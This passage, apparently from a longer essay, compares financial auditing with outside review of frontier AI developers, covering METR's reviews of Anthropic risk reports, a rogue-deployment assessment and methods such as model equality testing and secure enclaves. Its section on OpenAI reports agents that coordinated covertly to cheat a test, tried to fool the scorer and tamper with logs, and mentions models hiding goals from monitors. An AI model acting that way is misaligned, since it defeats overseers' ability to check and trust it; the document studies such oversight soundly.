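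The correction mattered because developers read the chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing "I will cheat on this test", the model may learn not to cheat, or it may only learn not to write the sentence. In its final review, METR still disagreed significantly with Anthropic on this point. It thought Opus 4 might be able to pursue unwanted goals without ever putting them into words.

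Nothing suggests that Anthropic lied, since its own investigation produced the correction. The people who first answered were honest but had not looked closely enough, and METR discovered that their answer was unreliable only by asking a second time. This casts some doubt on the answers METR did not follow up on.

METR also asked to check the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them and so could not repeat them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately, which is a good design. But METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, though one employee is unlikely to know about all ten subjects.

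METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute" either, though it received some details of how they were made. This measure combines the computing power behind a model with improvements in training methods, and Anthropic used it to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic redacted the estimates from the public version. According to METR, these estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 were the only redacted material that affected its assessment.

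An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of those 12 issues were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. Financial auditors also persuade companies to correct figures before publication, but readers of a clean opinion normally never learn how many corrections it took, so METR's count is useful.

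METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It based this conclusion partly on the models' limited abilities and on experience with earlier models, which outsiders could judge to some extent for themselves. METR did not describe its conclusion as reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance, the higher level, would be hard to justify because METR relied in part on one interview and an unverified estimate.

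### Judging what the public cannot read

Anthropic had asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in its 2025 report, using four criteria:

1. Scope: how much the developer removed, and of what kind.
2. Justification: whether the reasons it gave publicly fit the text it removed.
3. Balance: whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
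4. Materiality: whether the missing text bears on any substantive disagreement between the evaluator and the developer.

METR used them again in March 2026 for a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers five redacted passages, four of which Anthropic had attributed to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the reason for the fifth. METR thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside, but that none of the five would have added much to the public's understanding of the risk.

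These complaints are small, but they are useful because someone outside Anthropic had compared each stated reason with the underlying text, which a reader cannot do.

The criteria do not cover information that a developer left out of its report. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and METR did not judge whether the report should have included each answer. Two of the answers that METR disclosed concerned an AI system that Anthropic had used to scan Opus 4.6's training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. The scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic staff made a basic check of those tasks and found that they looked no worse than the rest, which largely settled METR's concern.

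Anthropic's other answer was about SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that its experiments had flaws and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed flaws. A good auditor who learns of a mistake also becomes more worried about unnoticed mistakes elsewhere, even if the correction favours the client.

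Anthropic's evidence was weakest on how capable the model was. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom in the end believed that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. Three had originally called this likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and it could not tell how much without a fuller description.

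If the 16 were a random sample of similar employees, the statistics used for audit samples would put the 95% upper bound on the share who agreed at 17% with no positive answers and at about 55% with five. The five employees may have misread the question at first, which would be a good reason to correct their answers. An auditor would still want to see the original answers and ask the five in private why they changed them.

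METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about one of the four main claims supporting that conclusion, which was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide unwanted goals from Anthropic's tests. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic revised its report after reading a draft of METR's review, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues from the review. METR published both versions of the review and recommended the one based on the original report. It also expected Anthropic to update the public report with the changes. Publishing both versions was sensible because readers could see what Anthropic claimed before and after METR objected.

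Under the agreement, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, and readers knew this only because METR told them. In the end METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

### A sound conclusion with poor support

In May 2026 METR reviewed a section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

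The evidence again included a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such matters. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it.

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", the opposite of the FRC's rule for missing items in a sample. The survey was small, so one answer mattered more than it would in a large survey, and "no" was presumably the answer that helped Anthropic's case.

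METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. In auditing terms, METR had carried out alternative procedures. The outcome would not fit neatly into the table of audit opinions, because an opinion on accounts covers whether the figures are right, not how well management argued for them. A developer's safety report contains both a claim and an argument for it, so an evaluator may have to give a verdict on each.

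A report can withhold most of its evidence from readers without redacting anything. The section contained no redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on nonpublic evidence that Anthropic had only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

### Four companies and a silent exit

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR made its own assessment rather than starting from a document that a developer had written. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust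 against the companies' defences.

This approach avoids the weakness of Facebook's privacy assessments, in which the assessor tested a list of controls that management wrote. METR could also draw on a direct test of the controls, from which an auditor learns more than from reading about them. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

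The report opens by stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. METR explained that its threshold for importance was fairly high, and that it had removed several interesting details supporting its main claims without noting each removal. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR attributed some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with developers.

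The companies could not veto the report, which was a clear improvement on the March review. But each could leave at any point before approving the use of its nonpublic information, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. If a fifth company had joined, seen that the evidence looked bad and left, the published report could have looked the same, and the redaction statement would still have been accurate.

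A silent exit is therefore worse for readers than an auditor's resignation, after which they can at least see that the audit report is missing. It also stops the unravelling that Grossman described, because readers cannot hold a company's absence against it if they don't know whether it ever took part. METR presumably offered these terms because some companies would otherwise have refused to begin, and reviewing four companies on weak terms may well be better than reviewing one on strong terms. The weak terms become harder to defend once developers are used to such reviews.

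### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test called ExploitGym. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI in August to investigate and spent a total of six days on its premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the three investigators found about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board when they should have been working separately. The agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the results, and also tried to tamper with logs.

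noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Forged evidence in a company audit normally comes from managers or their accomplices, and an auditor can ask who stood to gain. Here the AI system under investigation had a hand in its own records, so even a fully cooperative developer might pass on false evidence in good faith. OpenAI had not known that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Had anyone asked OpenAI during the attack to sign a statement that its agents were behaving, it could have done so sincerely.

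The investigators' redaction statement has nearly the same wording as the one in the four-company report. Readers can therefore find the important gaps in the text, but they cannot tell how much material OpenAI removed that the investigators considered unimportant.

The limits OpenAI set beforehand may have mattered more than its redactions. Fortune reports that OpenAI requested the analysis and restricted it to 7 to 13 July, when many of the key events took place. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, so the investigators apparently looked at some earlier events too. The public had to rely mainly on OpenAI's own 37-page report for the days after the attack, including OpenAI's response.

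Three people could not have done a full investigation in six days anyway. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR believes that for that, outsiders would need to run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Searching the training data might show whether OpenAI's training had rewarded such behaviour before, which is probably what other developers most need to know. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the American agency investigating air crashes has, required by law if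 necessary.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has built safeguards against them.

The longer assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's list of what it received, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, data on staff numbers and code, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in the subject met METR often and did much of the data collection and some of the analysis.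 This probably saved weeks, but it also made METR depend on them for more than access.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In support, an index of test scores that Anthropic compiles had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released, so outsiders cannot reproduce it by testing the public ones.

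METR estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI, although it was very unsure of that number. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR was right to discount these estimates, even though they supported its conclusion. The employees had answered with little effort, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may just spend more time waiting for experiments to finish.

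METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what they covered. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for such an important question.

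METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, in the next 12 months. It also wrote that it was not confident in this view, and that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, according to thezvi, so readers can't judge whether METR should change its view again.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said Anthropic made them because the details were commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration could help others go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought the company had made the right decision but was still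 weighing it.

The second reason is serious, but like the case for protecting trade secrets, it applies most strongly to the most informative evidence. thezvi endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, but even a subpoena might not settle the matter. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the evidence together, and that METR's team disagreed about some of it.

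METR's access and the public's view of the evidence did not grow together:

| Subject and date | Evidence METR had | Main gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, checklist answers, one interview | METR could not verify the compute estimates | Agreed that sabotage risk was low |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Little evidence to set an upper limit on the model's abilities | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
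| Automated research, May 2026 | The report and some nonpublic material | A weak survey, and much evidence given only in summary | The report did not support its conclusion, which METR accepted on other evidence |
| Four companies, early 2026 | Internal models with unedited reasoning, nonpublic information | Nobody outside can tell whether a company left | Small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not |
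| OpenAI incident, August 2026 | Six days on site | A period that OpenAI defined | The agents had coordinated to cheat |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Readers could not see most of the best evidence | Progress had roughly doubled in speed |

METR takes no payment for this work, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. No second evaluator has examined the evidence METR reviewed, whereas BDO examined the same evidence as EY after EY left Super Micro. SecureBio's review of another chapter of Anthropic's August risk report could at least provide a second opinion on how carefully Anthropic supports its claims.

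### Whether Anthropic restated its August report

METR's other report of 5 November concerned the August risk report's section on automated research. Anthropic had written in August that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the public version, a private version and other nonpublic data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

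The figures "not yet twice as fast" in August and "about twice" in November do not necessarily contradict each other, because Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared progress with an earlier period. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it was and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast (2.0 ÷ 1.2). By this rough calculation, Anthropic's August statement could have been true even in October. METR's criticism must therefore rest on more than these two numbers, and Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could explain it.

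On 10 November Anthropic filed an amended S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public. In it, Anthropic stated that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A speed-up counts towards the threshold if Anthropic has observed it or expects it. Anthropic relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and specifically not on what it had observed from current ones.

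That was an important admission, but probably not a restatement. The August report covered the period to 15 July, while Anthropic's November statement described its position four months later and what it expected after that. Accountants similarly distinguish an error from a change of estimate. If one of the furniture wholesaler's customers goes bankrupt in November, the wholesaler writes off the debt in November and doesn't change its August figures. It must correct those figures only if it knew, or should have known, in August that the customer could not pay.

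METR's finding suggests that in August Anthropic already had evidence of faster progress than it told the public. By relying on expectations, Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that it had such evidence. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR had said that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Five days later, she and Anthropic agreed that it had been met, but an outsider can't tell whether they agreed on the reason.

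The dates do not show that METR caused the filing either. McCandlish had written on 5 November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, including an account of where it stood against its safety policy. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and American law makes a company liable for material misstatements in the registration document, so its lawyers would have had good reason to want the threshold mentioned even if METR had never visited.

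Other changes to Anthropic's reports come closer to a restatement. After its March and May reviews, METR expected Anthropic to update reports it had already published, correcting their claims about the same models but leaving the overall verdict unchanged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic lowered the safety verdict it had given itself in February and revealed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months. If the filters were already off in February, anyone who relied on them when reading that month's report relied on a missing safeguard.

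## Evidence an AI auditor can gather without the developer's help

In the spring of 2013, engineers from West Virginia University measured the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. Two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although they passed the official laboratory test. The engineers did not need Volkswagen's permission, whereas METR could review AI developers only with access the developers granted. Alternative procedures can overcome a scope limitation in a company audit, but how far they can do so in AI depends heavily on the claim being audited.

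### Volkswagen's diesels

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, commissioned the tests. Researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars exceeded the limits there by four to seven times on the road. According to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre, the ICCT hoped to show European legislators that diesels sold in America were cleaner. The project was cheap, with an award of about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

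For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues rented two cars from separate agencies and got a third from a private owner. They checked all three for faults, fitted portable instruments and drove five fixed routes through Californian cities, along motorways and up a mountain. One car also covered nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. The Californian air regulator ran two of the cars through the official test cycle in its own laboratory.

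| Car | Official laboratory test (limit about 0.04 g/km) | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Vehicle B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Vehicle C | Not part of this comparison | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route |

The report did not name the makes of the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst as Volkswagens.

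The design ruled out several innocent explanations. The cars had no fault codes, and the team had compared its portable instruments with the laboratory's. The road tests began with warm engines, which pollute less than cold ones. Vehicle C met the limit on most of the routes, so a diesel could comply. Thompson and colleagues still could not establish the cause, and they warned against generalising from three cars.

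They delivered their report in May 2014. According to CAFEE, Volkswagen admitted on 3 September 2015 that it had used a "defeat device", the legal term for a feature that weakens emission controls in normal driving. By then American regulators had made it clear that they would not approve the company's next diesels without an explanation. The road tests exposed the discrepancy, but finding out the reason required an authority that could block sales.

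The outsiders could get that far because Volkswagen sold the whole product to the public. The emissions limit was published, the test instruments were small enough to fit in the car, and the manufacturer could not take back a rented car. Most commercial AI models, however, stay on the developer's computers, and customers can only send them requests.

### Questions to the public model

Anyone with an account can ask a public AI model questions and record the answers, which researchers call black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this level of access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. A developer's documents, by contrast, may describe only the system it intended to build.

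Black-box tests are best at disproving claims. If a developer says its model never helps with a certain kind of crime, one helpful answer disproves the claim. A long run of refusals is weaker evidence. If an auditor sends 3,000 randomly chosen harmful requests and the model refuses them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%, by the method used earlier for missing payment approvals. If users send a million such requests a month, as many as 1,000 could still succeed. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the sample, and people trying to get round a safeguard don't choose their requests at random.

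Systems and companies may behave differently when someone is testing them, so a good result supports a narrower claim than it seems to. An auditor also cannot use a public account to test an unreleased model, find out how the developer trained the public one, or see how the developer's staff use AI internally.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives further reasons why query-only access falls short. Auditors can't test every possible input, so they mainly find the failures they think to look for. They also can't separate a model from the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may be safe, or a filter may have blocked a request the model would have answered. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't help much, because the explanation may not match the process that produced the answer.

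With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's weights and internal calculations and use them to search for failures much more efficiently. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. Casper and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

They also give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only try many conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal calculations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, that is stronger evidence that the model will not tailor its answers to either group.

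Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which covers the developer's methods, training data, source code and internal test results. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from more access, but readers can judge the argument for themselves.

Experience since 2024 supports the case for outside-the-box access. For example, METR learned by questioning Anthropic that training might have put pressure on a model's written reasoning, which it could not have settled by questioning the public model. METR's published reviews are less informative about the value of examining weights, because they rest mostly on other evidence. Black-box evidence is still useful, as METR drew some confidence from the public's use of Claude Opus 4.6.

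### Checking which model answers

A safety test is of little use to customers if they get a different model from the one the auditor tested. Companies that run models for others have a motive to substitute a smaller or compressed model, because it costs less to run.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem, which means deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even identical models will give different answers. The auditor therefore compares how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets:

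difference = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between the sets

Similarity is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from the copy matches an answer from the service at only 9. The difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

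To see whether a difference of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random sets, recalculate the difference, and repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 shuffles produce a difference of 6 or more, the auditor concludes at the usual 5% level that the service is not running the same model in the same way.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and each test cost less than a dollar. With a 5% false-alarm rate, only one or two would fail by chance if all 31 ran the published weights. A failure does not prove fraud, since a provider may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its software. A dishonest provider could also pass, because the test's median detection rate was 77% in simulations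 with about ten answers per prompt.

An auditor who tests a model through an unofficial reseller runs a particular risk of measuring the safety of the wrong model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked 24 model services from three such resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the obscure facts they can recall, found that 7 of 28 reseller services were inconsistent with the models they advertised. These results don't show that developers swap their own models.

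Checking a developer's own closed model is harder because outsiders have no trusted copy to compare it with. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that programs trained to recognise a model by its writing did no better than guessing at telling the original from a compressed version. The probabilities a model assigns to each word reveal much more, but a provider can withhold them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-based method could reliably catch a determined provider.

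An auditor can look for changes in a closed model by keeping a few hundred answers from the version it tested before release, then sending the same prompts with the same settings after launch and comparing the answers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This would help auditors compare results, provided someone can check that the developer applies the identifiers honestly.

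### Downloadable weights

Some developers publish their models' weights. Auditors can download such a model, run it on their own computers, study its internal calculations and train it further to see what it can do without its safeguards. The developer cannot interrupt this work or alter the downloaded copy.

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can use them to check many claims about what the model can do and how easily someone could misuse it. The auditor cannot learn from the weights alone which data the developer used, whether it has a stronger model in-house, or how its employees use either model. Open models can also provide clues about closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on closed models were first developed on open models.

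### Employees and victims

An auditor without access has to check claims about training, unreleased models and internal use by finding people who know about them. OpenAI chooses which current employees Apollo may interview, but a developer cannot choose which former employees an auditor approaches. However, confidentiality agreements may keep former employees from talking, they may not know what has happened since they left, and some have a grievance. Current employees know more than former ones but risk more by talking.

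Whistleblowers deserve serious attention, since employees exposed more of the corporate frauds studied by Dyck, Morse and Zingales than auditors did. Whistleblowers' reports are most useful when they include documents or details that the auditor can check elsewhere. For example, an employee who says the developer skipped a safety test might give the date, the model and the name of the colleague who cancelled the test.

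The absence of a whistleblower is more reassuring when more employees would know if a developer's claim were false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the claim is false, and that each employee who knew it was false would have a 5% chance of speaking out within a year, independently of the others. If ten employees would know, the chance that at least one speaks out is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10), so a year of silence lowers the probability that the claim is false only from 20% to 13%. If 100 employees would know, at least one would almost certainly speak out, and a year of silence lowers the probability to about 0.1%. In practice employees influence each other, so the 0.1% figure is too optimistic. Still, an auditor can infer more from silence about a filter that hundreds of staff use than from silence about a training decision made by five people.

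Incidents can leave evidence with victims. Hugging Face had its own logs of the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which an investigator could compare with OpenAI's account. A single incident can disprove the claim that a developer's controls always contain its agents. The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence that the controls work, because agents may misbehave inside the company without harming outsiders. Outsiders also rarely know how much work the agents did, so they usually can't calculate incident rates. If one developer has twice as many incidents as another but its agents do four times as much work, its incident rate is half as high.

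California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither rule gives a private auditor a right to the information.

### Records held by suppliers

Cloud companies and chip makers hold records that a developer cannot easily rewrite. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes a proposal for cloud companies to act as record-keepers and verifiers for regulators. Their records could help test a claim about the size of a training run. For example, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Suppose a developer claims to have stayed below that line, but a cloud company's records show that it rented 20,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 calculations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, the total is:

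20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^25

The developer therefore had about six times the computing power it needed to cross the threshold, and an auditor should ask what it did with the rest. The auditor could not tell from the invoices, because a developer can use the same chips to serve customers or run small experiments.

The computing power used to train a model is also an unreliable guide to what the model can do. Ansari explains that an ability that takes 10^26 training calculations in one system may take only 10^24 in another that uses more computing power on each answer.

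Chip makers' sales records could cover the hardware in a developer's own data centres, but they show even less about how it is used. An auditor has no general right to either kind of record. Like the shipping company's bank, a supplier may refuse to reply without its customer's permission. Some cloud companies also own shares in the developers they supply, so they are not fully independent sources of evidence.

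### Proving facts without revealing secrets

A developer can let an auditor test a model without handing it over. One way is to run the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its contents so that even the computer's operator can't read them. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the software inside, so both sides can check that only the agreed code is running.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation that Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call the first on a proprietary, frontier-class model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluator AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. Neither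 evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

The cost of running a model in an enclave depends on the hardware. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that a compressed 8-billion-parameter model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens to run in an enclave, compared with $0.12 for an uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics chip. Most of the difference arose because the enclave had to use a general-purpose processor. Cai and colleagues ran a model of the same size on a graphics chip with built-in protection, and under heavy load it produced only about 3% fewer tokens per second. These models were small, so the figures don't establish the cost of testing the largest ones.

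Enclaves also need auditing. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in one such system, eight of them high-severity.

With cryptographic proofs, an auditor can rely on mathematics instead of trusting the hardware. The developer commits to a model by publishing a fingerprint of it, and can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from that model without revealing the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system that took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a test of 500 questions, with one run each, would take about 54 hours. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but its proofs are larger and include some of the model's weights.

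*zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a certificate for the outcome of training, which takes 41 to 59 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. The amount of computation does not grow with the number of training steps, because the certificate does not retrace them. The certificate therefore presumably could not show that the developer never penalised a model for writing down its reasoning.

All of these methods need the developer's consent. In the *Double Blind Evals* (2026) procedure, the developer supplies the model, both sides approve the code, and whichever side hosts the enclave can switch it off. The enclave shows which model the auditor tested, but the developer may use another one elsewhere. Schnabl and colleagues' design would give customers a signed proof that the model answering them matches the audited one, but only if the developer uses that design to run its service. Ansari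 judges that 15 of 20 mechanisms for overseeing deployed AI systems already have a basis in commercial technology, but that their readiness depends on the operator's cooperation.

Enclaves may still put some pressure on an unwilling developer, because they make it harder to refuse by citing the risk of theft. That pressure will grow if the tools become cheap and standard. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on research that will inform voluntary standards.

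The table compares what an auditor could learn about typical safety claims with and without the developer's help.

| Safety claim | Evidence available without the developer's help | What it can establish | What the developer would have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public model refuses dangerous requests | Tests through an ordinary account | That the claim is false, or an upper limit on failures for similar requests | The model without its filters |
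| Customers get the model that the evaluator tested | A two-sample test against published weights or saved answers | That the answers have changed, though not why | Signed proof of the model's identity |
| A downloadable model lacks a dangerous ability | The weights, including tests after further training | A fairly strong conclusion about that model | Training data and the developer's own test results |
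| A closed model lacks a dangerous ability | Tests of the public version | That the ability exists, if a test reveals it | A version without safeguards, and access to its weights |
| Training stayed below a computing threshold | Suppliers' records, if the supplier agrees or the law compels it | Whether the developer had enough computing power to cross it | Logs showing what the chips did |
| Training did not penalise the model for revealing bad intentions | Accounts from former staff and whistleblowers | That the claim is doubtful, if the details check out | Training records and staff interviews |
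| An unreleased model poses little risk | Leaks and staff accounts | Very little, unless they include documents | The model and internal test results |
| Monitoring catches misbehaving agents inside the company | Victims' records and whistleblower reports | That monitoring failed in a particular case | Complete logs, and permission to attack the monitoring system |

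## How audit opinions, resignation and restatement would work for AI safety claims

An evaluator who queries a model for three weeks and one who spends two years inside the developer might both report that they found nothing wrong. Readers of a company audit can tell from the words "reasonable" or "limited" assurance how much work the auditor did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to give readers of AI audits the same information. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AVERI to promote outside audits of AI developers (Fortune, 2026).

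### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says, including about training | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs and training data, computing records, and staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
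| 3, high | Several years | Model weights, all training data, and any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, the hardware itself and sites visited at short notice | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

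At level 1, auditors can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but they will probably miss one that takes skill to bring out. They cannot find a system the company never mentioned. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called this level the peak of current practice and counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. They concede that such work would not qualify as an audit under some other professions' standards. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 came closer to level 2.

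Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, check that customers get the same model the auditors examined, and ask staff how decisions are made in practice. They can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not a well-hidden second system.

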